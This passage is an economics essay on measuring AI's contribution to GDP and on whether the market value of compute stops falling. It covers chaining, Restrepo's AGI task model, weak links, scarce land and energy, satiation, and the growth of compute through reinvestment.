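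AI output may be growing too fast for yearly chaining to be accurate. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew by 2,500 percent in a year, or 26-fold. Suppose that AI is 1 percent of spending and that its price also falls 26-fold, which keeps its share constant. With continuous chaining, AI contributes 3.3 percentage points to growth. With the geometric mean, it contributes 3.7 points in four quarterly steps and 12 points in a single yearly step. The error hasn't mattered yet, since official price indexes probably miss most of the improvement in AI. But if a statistical agency corrected its AI prices and kept chaining once a year, it could report a boom that came mostly from the length of the steps.

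### Does real GDP ignore technological revolutions?

John Wentworth was puzzled that US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. A laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection would each have cost many times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made them. It seemed to him that real GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds at 1960 prices.

His explanation uses an economy of apples and brass. In the first year, people buy three units of each good at $1 per unit. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units. The price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has grown by 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50.

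Wentworth argues that real GDP uses recent prices, so it gives almost no weight to whatever has become cheap and mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He concludes that smooth GDP growth in the past is no evidence that powerful AI will arrive smoothly, because statisticians would calculate GDP at the prices that follow any sudden jump, and something will always remain expensive.

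The weak point in Wentworth's argument is chaining, which he mentions in a disclaimer. In 1996, the BEA stopped using a single year's prices to calculate real GDP. Another commenter notes that chained figures are now standard, partly because falling computer prices had made the old method sensitive to the choice of base year. Wentworth tried chaining and thought it made little difference in the long run, though he accepts that it shows strong growth for a few years before the price has fallen far.

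The choice of method makes more difference than that. If *X* jumped tenfold in one year in the σ = 0.5 economy, closing prices would show growth of 9 percent, which does look smooth, but the official method would show 145 percent. In the apples and brass example, if one constant σ explains both years, it is about 0.7, because the price fell tenfold while the quantity rose fivefold. Output then rose by 95 percent, well above the 36 percent his argument relies on.

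In the longest exchange below the post, a commenter defends GDP because prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers. He argues that GDP therefore works over short periods and that nobody can ask more of it. He also sees no defect in giving cheap goods low weights. His example is wine made in 2058, which nobody can buy today at any price but which will be ordinary in 2058. Its cost will have fallen infinitely without changing anything important.

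Wentworth answered that his claim was about information. He said the GDP curve looks almost the same with or without an electronics revolution, so nobody can tell from the curve whether one happened. The commenter replied that this is false in standard models, where a good with elastic demand can dominate growth.

Each of them is right for some values of σ. When σ is 0.5, output is 1.98 if *X* is 100 and 2.00 if *X* is a million, so we can't use GDP to tell a large revolution from a gigantic one, though we can tell either from no revolution, when output would be 1. When σ is 2, each further increase in *X* clearly raises output. Where the curve flattens, it's because the extra work is worth little to the people who buy it.

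Old prices fail for a related reason. Wentworth suggested that rich people in 1960 would have traded a hundred houses for an iPhone. Another commenter answered that one of them might have, but nobody could have sold a hundred iPhones for a hundred houses each. Wentworth later agreed that 1960 prices don't measure well-being either, but he still considers earlier prices the right basis for judging how strange the future would look to people today. Trammell disagrees, and gives the example of oceans turning into orange juice. Output measured at today's juice price would explode, but the only change would be free orange juice for people near the coast.

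One reply extends the apples and brass example to progress in both goods. If the cost of making each had halved, growth would have been 50 percent at either year's prices, compared with 36 percent from a tenfold improvement in brass alone. By that reasoning, growth was fast in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because many industries improved at once, and an economy that improves only its information technology would need far faster progress there to grow as quickly.

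### Where chaining itself breaks down

Chaining can also produce spurious growth. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, a tongue-in-cheek post from 2024, follows two goods through a cycle. Buyers switch from the cheap good to the expensive one, the two prices swap, buyers switch back, and the prices swap back. After four years every price and quantity is back where it started, but chained GDP has grown 25.5-fold.

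In the two-input economy, people change what they buy only when relative prices or their incomes change, and always along the same curve, so such a cycle can't happen. The cycle in the post starts with buyers switching goods at unchanged prices. A commenter also points out that anyone who expected the cycle could buy each good while it was cheap, store it and sell it later, which would flatten the price swings.

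A more serious objection, from Trammell, is that real preferences aren't homothetic. A billionaire spends a smaller share of income on food than a poor person. When spending shares depend on income, chained GDP depends on the path the economy took as well as where it ended up.

His example starts with an economy that produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People get tired of food faster than of music, so their spending shifts to quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Everyone has as much food as before, plus music, and is better off. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have exactly what they would have had if quartets had never been invented, but measured GDP would be lower.

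AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, by making existing goods abundant while creating new ones whose supply grows more slowly. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use the example of Nathan Rothschild to show how much new goods can matter. Rothschild was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. Ten times as much of everything then on sale would not have saved him, because antibiotics did not exist yet.

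None of this affects the two-input calculation, because a constant-elasticity function assumes homothetic preferences, but it does affect forecasts of GDP over decades. Trammell thinks full automation is likely, but he gives about even odds that GDP growth will never exceed ten times its current rate. Those odds include a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back. If everything is automated, his central case is growth at a million to ten million times today's rate, though he says it could also be slower than today's.

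## Whether the market value of compute stops falling

In most of the calculations so far, each additional unit of compute earns less than the one before, and nothing stops the fall. In Restrepo's October 2025 model, however, the real value of a unit of compute settles at a positive constant once AI can do every kind of work that growth depends on, and output then grows as fast as compute. That constant may be far below what compute earns today, and the result requires compute to replace manual labor as well as thinking.

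### Work that growth can't do without

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks. People or compute can do each of them, and the amount of a task that gets done is

X(task) = L(task) + Q(task)/α(task)

where *L* is the human labor on the task, *Q* the compute on it, and α the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, which is how he defines AGI. It's a weak condition in one respect, because α can be so large that nobody would bother. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit, and that production has constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every task doubles output.

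A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows forever. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. All other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. He suggests that hospitality, design, customer support and possibly academic economics are supplementary.

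This definition covers more than inputs that are hard to replace. In the two-input economy, physical work is a bottleneck even when σ is 2. More cognitive work alone can then raise output without limit, but the price of physical work also rises without limit.

Compute ends up in every bottleneck because of this rising price. Suppose only people do one such task while compute expands all the others. The value of one more unit of the task rises until it exceeds the value of the compute needed to produce it, and firms then move compute to the task. AI and people would not stay specialized in what each does relatively best, as countries do in trade, because the human workforce is fixed and a growing economy would soon need more of the task than people can supply.

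### Why output becomes proportional to compute

Once compute works in every bottleneck, people and compute draw on a common pool. Someone who does a task that would otherwise take four units of compute frees those four units for other work, so the economy produces as much as if it had four more units and one person fewer. Let *H* be the compute needed to replace the whole workforce. If all work is a bottleneck, the economy has Q + H units to spread over its tasks. Double that total and it can do twice as much of everything, which under constant returns doubles output. Therefore

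Y = A(Q + H)

for some positive constant *A*. One more unit of compute adds *A* to output however much there already is, so in a competitive market *r* equals *A*. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds a further amount, but a limited one, since firms would automate it if it became valuable enough.

The two-input economy with σ at 0.5 shows how much this changes. Each unit of compute does one unit of cognitive work, and people supply one unit of physical work. Now suppose four units of compute can also do one unit of physical work.

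| Compute | Output if only people do physical work | Revenue per unit of compute | Output if compute can do it too | Revenue per unit of compute | Compute's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.222 | 1.33 | 0.222 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.0165 | 3.11 | 0.222 | 71% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 23.1 | 0.222 | 96% |

(The last three columns belong to the economy in which compute can do both kinds of work.)

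Up to two units of compute, each unit is worth more in cognitive work than in physical work, so the two economies look the same. At two units, one more unit of physical work adds 0.889 to output. Doing that work takes four units of compute, so each adds 0.222, the same as it would in cognitive work. Beyond that point, firms put two thirds of their new compute into physical work, and the value of a unit of compute stays at 0.222.

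With 100 units of compute, the economy produces 23.1 and compute earns 22.2 in total, so output per unit and revenue per unit are nearly equal. If people still did all the physical work, average output per unit of compute would be about a hundred times what the last unit added.

Compute's share of income falls from 50 to 33 percent before rising towards 100 percent, so an early fall would not show that compute was losing importance. People's pay rises from 0.5 to 0.889 and stays there. To indicate how far away the end state is, Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Matching eight billion brains would therefore take roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ calculations a second. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, computers would reach that level in about 12 to 17 years. Compute would then receive about half of all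 income, if the other conditions held and brains are the right comparison.

The value of compute can even rise if AI also does the research. In Restrepo's extended model, technology improves at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If, for illustration, β is 3 and compute grows 30 percent a year, technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 40 percent. Each unit of compute used in production then earns 10 percent more every year. Growth stays steady because the model takes the growth of compute as given.

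### A steady fall or sudden jumps

How compute's value reaches the constant depends on what is scarce. In one of Restrepo's two transitions, developers already know how to automate the tasks, but compute is too scarce to make automating them worthwhile. The value of compute then falls continuously towards *A*, as in the table, and firms automate the tasks that need the least compute first. In this case, a modeler who holds today's revenue per unit of compute constant overstates what each unit will earn later.

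In the other transition, compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms. Suppose the economy in the table already has 10 units of compute when someone discovers how to automate physical work. The value of a unit immediately jumps from 0.0165 to 0.222, a 13-fold rise, and output rises by 71 percent. People's pay falls from 1.65 to 0.89 because only they could do the scarce work before. If more tasks were left to automate, the value of compute would then start falling again until the next discovery.

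The real path probably mixes the two. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect compute to be the bottleneck for some tasks and algorithms for others in *Discussion*, their comment on the model. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people would often remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Rising rents for old chips are consistent with the second transition. In Patel's June 2026 interview, Alex Imas said the H100 rent rose because AI had created a new kind of use for computing, which made its value "jump back up". The higher rent is evidence that the value of compute can rise, but we can't tell from it whether this was a single jump before a further fall or the start of a lasting floor.

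### Compute has to include machines and energy

The result depends heavily on what counts as compute. Physical work such as bricklaying takes more than chips, so for that work Restrepo reinterprets *Q* as a bundle of computing and energy, and assumes that AI can control whatever machines it needs. In the table's last row, about 65 of the 100 units do physical work. In practice, much of the cost of those units would be for robots and electricity.

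The constant *A* is therefore the value of the bundle. If chip factories expand faster than robot factories and power plants, the extra chips can do only cognitive work, and their value keeps falling, as in the third column. Chips keep their value only if the rest of the bundle grows with them. This condition is explicit in models where AI workers and machines are built together.

Compute also has to keep growing. Restrepo assumes it will and cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second. Thompson and colleagues report that annual gains in ordinary processors slowed from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If the cost of automating a task stops falling while it is still above the wage, the economy may never buy enough compute for its market value to reach the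 constant.

Even if everything goes as assumed, the model doesn't say how large *A* is. In the example, it depends on how much compute physical work needs:

A = 2/(1 + √α)²

This gives 0.222 when α is 4 and 0.0165 when α is 100. At α = 100, compute therefore loses 97 percent of its initial value before the fall stops.

### Tasks that resist automation

Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or folding clothes, are often harder for machines than mathematics or chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) adds the possibility that an essential physical task can never be automated, which means its α is infinite. Labor then keeps a positive share of income, and output no longer grows in proportion to compute. In Bara's version with equal shares for cognitive and physical work, ten times as much compute raises output 3.16-fold, so the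 value of each unit of compute falls by 68 percent.

If α is large but finite, the market value of compute still stops falling, only later. In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and automation reaches cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The dates mean little, because the example treats an estimate of the world's compute per second as compute per year and has only about half a million workers. The ratio is more informative. With an α of ten million in the formula above, *A* is 0.0000002, so the value of compute would fall to one part in 2.5 million of its initial level before it stabilized, which is too low for the floor to matter to investors.

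Jones and Tonetti make the general argument that scarce tasks, which they call "weak links", limit output. Jones gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that checking AI's work will be the last weak link, with the 1 percent of work that is human oversight limiting the other 99 percent.

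How much room weak links leave depends on σ. This table applies Jones and Tonetti's formula for the rise in output when all other tasks become infinitely productive:

| Share of tasks that stay with people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 100-fold |
| 1% | 7.2-fold | about 1,200-fold |

Their preferred value is 0.3. The other column matches the default in Epoch AI's GATE model, which largely explains why GATE's developers are less worried. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE exceeds 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. When they added obstacles, including uncertain investors and workers who can't switch to the remaining tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated.

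These results show that weak links need not prevent a boom. They are weaker evidence that compute keeps its value afterwards, because each column has a ceiling near which another chip adds almost nothing. GATE also does not model robotics separately, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

A more direct reply is that the list of weak links keeps getting shorter. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that an economy with poorly substitutable tasks becomes fully automated in the limit if machines' productivity at every task grows without bound as data accumulate. Capital's share of income then rises, because the effect of automating new tasks outweighs the falling value of tasks already automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a similar finding by Davidson and colleagues that growth can explode despite bottlenecks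 if automation advances fast enough. But both results require automation to keep reaching new tasks, and the first assumes that no task stays permanently human.

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the idea that machines stay valuable because they take on new tasks. If US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had improved as fast as they actually did, capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by having ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated and when. If automation was actually half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

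Their simulations also show how little can be learned from current data about capital's long-run share of income. That share eventually falls to zero if humans always do 3 percent of tasks, rises to 100 percent with full automation, and stays at roughly 36 percent if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. But when machines improve at their historical pace, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improved as fast as in the computer industry, the three growth paths would diverge before 2060.

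Not every human task is a weak link. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, since human struggle is the point of sport. But they show that the economy can still grow without limit as long as AI can do enough of the other tasks and the value of one more match stays bounded. A permanently human task stops compute's value from settling only if people would pay ever more for that task as they got richer.

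### Fixed land and energy

Suppose AI can do all human work, including manual work. Land is still limited, and so are minerals and energy. In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett writes output as

Y = T · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

with technology *T*, labor *L* (human or AI), capital *K* and land *W*. The exponents, whose *a* has nothing to do with the productivity of compute, add up to one. Land can't grow, so labor and capital together have decreasing returns. Barnett's subject is wages, but since people and AI are interchangeable in his model, the value of AI labor falls with them.

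The size of the effect depends on land's share of income, *c*. If *c* is 5 percent, ten times as much labor and capital yields 8.9 times the output, and a unit of AI labor loses 11 percent of its value. If *c* is 20 percent, the loss is 37 percent. A shortage of capital, such as robots, can cause larger losses. If AI labor grows tenfold while capital stays fixed, and labor's exponent is 0.6, each unit loses 60 percent of its value. Barnett thinks this kind of shortage may come first.

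Better technology can make up for scarce land. With labor and capital growing 2.6-fold a year and *c* at 5 percent, technology would have to improve by about 5 percent a year to keep the value of AI labor constant. Barnett thinks AI-driven research could more than offset the scarcity of land for many years, but not forever. Even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, further growth in labor and capital lowers the value of AI labor.

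Restrepo concedes that other scarce resources would undermine his argument that workers as a group gain from AGI, but says AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues answer that his results hold only if AI can substitute for materials, space and energy as well as for labor.

Energy differs slightly from land because running compute also takes energy. If power plants can't expand, neither can the amount of compute in use, so compute stays valuable even if factories could make more chips. However, the power company may collect most of the income. For a forecast of a decade or two, slow construction of machines and power plants is therefore a bigger threat to chip revenue than the ultimate limits of land.

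### Satiation and new kinds of goods

The value of compute could also keep falling because people have enough of what AI can make, even if every task is automated and no resource is scarce. Thompson and colleagues point out that the model's production function covers consumers' well-being as well as the production of goods. Constant returns then mean that someone with twice as much of everything values the next unit as highly as before.

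The market value of compute may keep falling rather than settle at a constant level. In Trammell's reading of Moore's law, the value of computation halves every 18 months. At this rate, a calculation would lose 99 percent of its value in ten years.

A falling price doesn't by itself show satiation. When manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply, buyers add uses until the last one is worth only the new price, and they may well spend more in total. The share of income going to computers is a better guide. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for US businesses, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. New uses therefore outpaced the falling price only for a few years. Most of these data predate the AI boom.

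In the interview with Patel, Trammell described what satiation would look like under full automation. He divided the economy into services where people want a human, such as ballet, and everything else. If machines make everything else, the quantity they produce could grow without limit while the value of one more unit falls even faster. For example, if the quantity doubles and the value of each unit falls to a third, total spending on machine-made goods falls by a third. A growing share of income would then go to dancers and others whose services people want from a human.

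Imas thinks this human sector could be much larger than ballet. Everything in a doctor's job except delivering the diagnosis might be automated, and patients might still pay extra for a person to do that. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for art prints. When only one copy existed, they valued a human-made print much more than an AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, but the AI-made print's value didn't change. This suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, though it is only weak evidence of how much of a rich economy's income would go to such things.

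Trammell nevertheless expects spending on machine-made goods to hold up, because the range of goods will expand. He imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago who knows that automation is coming and predicts that people will soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Continued spending on machine-made goods is Trammell's central prediction, but he says it could be wrong.

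The argument shows that a list of today's goods is a poor basis for predicting satiation, but not that new goods will arrive fast enough. If people want only a fixed amount of each kind of good, compute keeps its value only if the number of kinds grows as fast as compute does, which at present would mean 2.6-fold a year. Imas agrees that the outcome depends on how fast new kinds of goods appear relative to the growth of compute, and Patel noted that nobody can survey demand for a drug that doesn't exist yet.

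Whether the value of compute has stopped falling can also depend on what one measures it against. In Trammell's example, one robot can turn into 100 robots within a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. Compute that builds a fixed number of robots keeps a constant value measured in robots but could lose nearly all its value measured in ballet tickets. Trammell made the related point in an interview with Epoch AI that real GDP is not a quantity. Restrepo's constant avoids the problem only because his model has a single kind of output.

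Some people may never tire of what capital can provide. Patel noted that the richest people mostly reinvest their wealth. Trammell argued that people who never tire of what capital buys will save more than others, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth and their spending will determine what is valuable. A few such people, or AI systems with similar goals, would be enough. Imas objected that rich people have usually spent or given away their fortunes eventually, and that they would have less reason to keep investing if returns fell because everyone else had enough. Trammell replied that fortunes have often shrunk because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them, which might stop happening if their owners lived much longer.

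## Calculating how much new compute the revenue can buy

The effect of *r*, the revenue per unit of compute, on growth depends on *q*, the purchase price of the next unit. For example, a chip that earns $50,000 a year is a good investment at $20,000 but a bad one at $500,000.

Suppose firms own *Q* units of compute, which bring in *rQ* a year. Firms spend a share *s* of that on new compute (*s* is again the share of revenue that firms reinvest). At a price of *q*, the money buys *srQ/q* new units. Meanwhile, *δQ* old units wear out or become obsolete. Subtract these and divide by *Q*, and the yearly growth rate of compute is

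g = s·r/q − δ

The ratio r/q is what a unit earns in a year per dollar of its price. With *r* at 0.6 and *q* at 1, a unit earns back its price in 20 months. Here are three cases with *s* at 0.5 and δ at 0.2:

| | r | q | r/q | Growth of compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Revenue per unit halves | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −5% |
| Purchase price halves too | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10% |

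When revenue per unit halves, firms can no longer replace all the units that wear out, and compute shrinks by 5 percent a year. When the purchase price halves as well, growth returns to 10 percent, although each unit still earns half as much as before. Compute stays constant when r/q equals δ/s, which is 0.4 here.

A constant *s* is a strong assumption. In the first row, half of the revenue (0.3 per unit) goes to electricity, salaries and other costs. If those costs don't fall when *r* drops to 0.3, firms have nothing left to reinvest, and compute shrinks by 20 percent a year instead of 5 percent.

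The wear rate δ should cover only units that drop out of use. An old chip loses resale value when cheaper chips come out, and accountants record the loss as depreciation, but the chip still does the same work. The equation already includes the drop in chip prices through *q*, so adding the lost resale value to δ would count the price drop twice.

The calculation must also use the whole industry's revenue, counted once. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Where Anthropic rents existing machines, the money adds to *Q* only when the machines' owners buy more machines.

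### What a chip earns relative to its cost

H100 figures give a rough estimate of r/q. At the November 2026 rent of $3.10 an hour, a chip rented around the clock earns about $27,000 a year. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman put the price of an H100 at about $30,000.

Buildings and power equipment add to the cost of the chips. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that opposes the tariffs, equates a 25 percent tariff on chips with a 15.6 percent tax on data center construction. That implies chips make up about 62 percent of the cost. An H100 with its share of the data center therefore costs about $48,000, and r/q is about 0.56.

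If firms reinvested half of their revenue (*s* = 0.5) and δ were 0.2, compute would grow by 8 percent a year. If they reinvested all of it, compute would grow by about 44 percent. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. With half of revenue reinvested, growth that fast would require an r/q of 2.3.

This estimate mixes a 2024 price with a 2026 rent, and buyers now choose newer chips, which may earn more per dollar. But reinvestment at that rate could explain the growth only if the true figure were four times the estimate. Much of the money for new compute must therefore come from elsewhere, including outside investors.

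### When cheaper thinking makes chips cheaper

Engineers design chips, plan factories and write the software that runs them. If AI makes such work cheaper, *q* falls along with *p*. Let θ be the share of the cost of building compute that pays for cognitive work. If other prices stay the same and builders keep spending that share on cognitive work, a 1 percent fall in *p* lowers *q* by θ percent, so *q* varies as p^θ. Since r = pa,

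r/q = constant × a·p^(1−θ)

Suppose that *p* falls by 90 percent, *a* stays constant and growth starts at 10 percent:

| θ | Fall in q | Fall in r/q | Growth of compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | −17% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 80% | −14% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 60% | −8% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 21% | 4% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Cheaper chip design only partly offsets the fall in revenue. If revenue falls by 90 percent and θ is 0.3, the purchase price halves, so r/q falls by 80 percent. Compute keeps growing after a 90 percent fall in revenue only if θ is above about 0.82.

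The formula also assumes that builders can replace other inputs with cheap cognitive work, for example by designing a factory that needs less steel. If making a chip takes fixed amounts of every input, the same 90 percent fall in *p* lowers *q* by only 27 percent when θ starts at 0.3, and r/q falls by 86 percent.

At θ = 1, the price of cognitive work cancels out of r/q. Suppose a chip does ten people's work and building another takes 20 person-years of cognitive work and nothing else. Then r/q is 10/20, or 0.5 a year, whether a person-year sells for $50,000 or $5,000. For given *s* and δ, growth depends only on how much work a chip does and how much work it takes to make one.

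### Von Neumann's economy of goods that make each other

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) studies a whole economy of this kind, in which firms make goods from other goods, possibly in a circle. It assumes constant returns to scale and natural resources and labor that can expand without limit. It also assumes that workers consume only the necessities of life and that all other income goes back into production. Von Neumann proved that the economy's growth factor then equals its interest factor, and that the available technology alone determines both.

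In a small example, chips do the cognitive work and robots do the physical work. Building a chip takes one chip-year and four robot-years. Building a robot takes one chip-year and one robot-year. Nothing wears out, and owners reinvest everything.

An economy with three chips and six robots can build one more chip and two more robots in a year. That uses all three chip-years and all six robot-years, so the numbers of chips and robots both grow by a third. If a robot costs 1, then a chip costs 2, and each earns a third of its price per year. A chip therefore earns 0.67 per year, and its yearly earnings divided by its price, r/q, equals the growth rate.

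If better software doubles the work a chip does, the price of a unit of thinking, measured in robots, falls by 19 percent, but growth rises from 33 to 46 percent a year. Thinking is cheaper because there is more of it, and the extra thinking helps build everything faster.

In the original version of this economy, thinking makes up only a third of a chip's cost. Chips and robots also make the robots, so no input has a price set outside the economy. The formula with θ at 0.3 doesn't apply because it holds the price of everything else constant. A modeler who looks only at the design share of a chip's cost could wrongly conclude from the formula that a falling price of thinking should slow growth.

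Von Neumann's result that growth equals the rate of profit holds only if owners consume nothing. If they consume some of their profits, growth equals the profit rate times the share of profits they save, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*. This is close to the reinvestment equation, except that the profit rate already accounts for wear.

His assumption of unlimited labor was unrealistic for human workers, whose numbers grow slowly, but it fits better if machines do all the work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then replicate themselves. *AI industrial takeoff*, a series of LessWrong posts, applies the idea to real supply chains. It uses government input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from the others,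 to calculate how fast an automated economy's capital could reproduce itself.

### How much of the cost of compute is thinking?

There seems to be no direct estimate of θ for chips, data centers or power plants, but some figures narrow the range. In an example from Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, $30,000 of a $50,000 chip purchase is Nvidia's value added. If chips make up 62 percent of a data center's cost, Nvidia's value added is about 37 percent of the total cost.

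Much of Nvidia's part isn't payment for design work. Shulman described the markups on AI chips in 2024 as enormous, and attributed them to many companies trying to buy the chips at once. But the remaining 63 percent includes some cognitive work, such as that of engineers at the chip factories.

The whole economy provides a rough comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that labor's share of US output, including physical labor, fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labor at a third of GDP in their calculations. A θ of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable starting guess for compute, with a range of perhaps 0.1 to 0.5. If *p* fell by 90 percent, r/q would fall by 87 percent with a θ of 0.1 and by 68 percent with a θ of 0.5.

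Nvidia's markup may also soften the fall. If chips earn less, buyers will pay less for them, and a seller with a large markup can cut the price and still make a profit. If Nvidia's markup shrank from $30,000 to $5,000, the price of the chip would halve and the cost of the data center would fall by 31 percent. But this can happen only once, and when demand for chips surges, the markup grows and raises the cost of compute.

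For a forecast of the distant future, θ matters less than whether the supply chain still needs people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes Trammell's network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labor anywhere in its supply chain. By that standard, nothing is fully automated yet. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a transcript of Patel's interview with Imas and Trammell, points out that even where a machine does the final step, people did much of the work of making it.

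### If demand stays fixed

When *D*, *a* and *q* are all constant, reinvestment slows itself down, because *r* varies as Q^(−1/η). If compute wears out, it grows until r/q has fallen to δ/s, at which point firms can only just replace what they lose. The ceiling, as a multiple of the starting amount, is

(s·r₀/(q·δ))^η

where r₀ is the revenue per unit at the start. With the numbers from the first table, the expression in brackets is 1.5. Compute therefore stops growing at 2.25 times its starting level if η is 2, and at 1.22 times if η is 0.5.

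If compute never wears out, it has no ceiling, but its growth slows steadily:

Q = Q₀ · (1 + s·r₀·t/(η·q))^η

After a long time *t*, compute grows roughly as *t* to the power η. That means steady additions of the same size when η is 1, and growth with the square of time when η is 2. The next table shows compute as a multiple of its starting level, with η at 2 in the columns with fixed demand:

| Years | Constant r, 20% wear | Fixed demand, 20% wear | Fixed demand, no wear |
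|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 50 | 148 | 2.2 | 72 |

A modeler who holds *r* constant predicts that compute will grow to 148 times its starting level in 50 years. With fixed demand and the same wear, it actually grows to 2.2 times that level.

### Growing demand, better software and cheaper hardware

Compute can keep growing at a steady rate if something offsets the fall in *r*. In the long run r/q has to settle, because if compute grew any faster, r/q would fall and slow it down again. Putting this condition into the formula for *r* gives

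growth factor of Q = (growth factor of D) × (growth factor of a)^(η−1) / (growth factor of q)^η

Growing demand raises compute proportionally, whatever η is, but the effects of software and hardware depend on η. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a dollar's worth of new AI chips does 1.35 times as many calculations each year as the year before, so the chip part of *q* falls by 26 percent a year. In the table, all of *q* falls at that rate, *a* is set to the rough estimate of 1.8, and *D* grows by half each year, a rate chosen for illustration.

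| Change each year | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D grows by half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a rises 1.8-fold | 0.75 | 1 | 1.8 |
| q falls by 26% | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| All three | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

(The entries are yearly growth factors of compute. The 0.75 means that firms would want less compute each year, but compute can't shrink faster than it wears out.)

Cheaper hardware always raises the amount of compute that revenue can buy, and at η = 2 it alone raises compute by about 80 percent a year. Better software raises compute only if η is above one, the same condition under which more efficient furnaces raise total coal use in Jevons's example.

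The reinvested share *s* doesn't appear in the formula. A higher *s* speeds up growth for a while, but the additional compute then lowers *r* until growth returns to its old rate. If *s* doubles and η is 2, compute ends up four times as large as it would have been. Using g = s·r/q − δ with a constant *r* would wrongly imply that doubling *s* permanently raises growth, from 10 to 40 percent a year in the example.

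Reinvestment can also improve the software, since part of the new compute goes into training better models. In the Epoch AI essay on training and running models, total work grows as compute to the power 1+c when the split between the two stays the same. With *D* fixed, total revenue then grows as compute to the power

(1+c)(1−1/η)

If this exponent is one, revenue per unit of compute stays constant as compute grows. If it is above one, each round of reinvestment raises *r* and pays for a larger next round. For the exponent to exceed one, η has to be above 2 when *c* is 1, and above 3 when *c* is 0.5. The published elasticities are too unreliable to show whether η passes either threshold.

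*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a similar loop, in which more capable AI raises output and the output pays for more compute. In its main condition for acceleration, the paper assumes that a 1 percent rise in output raises the rate at which compute accumulates by 1 percent. Output can be either GDP or one firm's revenue. If it is one firm's revenue, the paper also assumes that the firm can buy more chips without changing their price much. That is reasonable for a small firm, but when all AI companies expand at once, the price of the work they sell falls and the price of chips may rise.

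### Machines and AI workers that grow together

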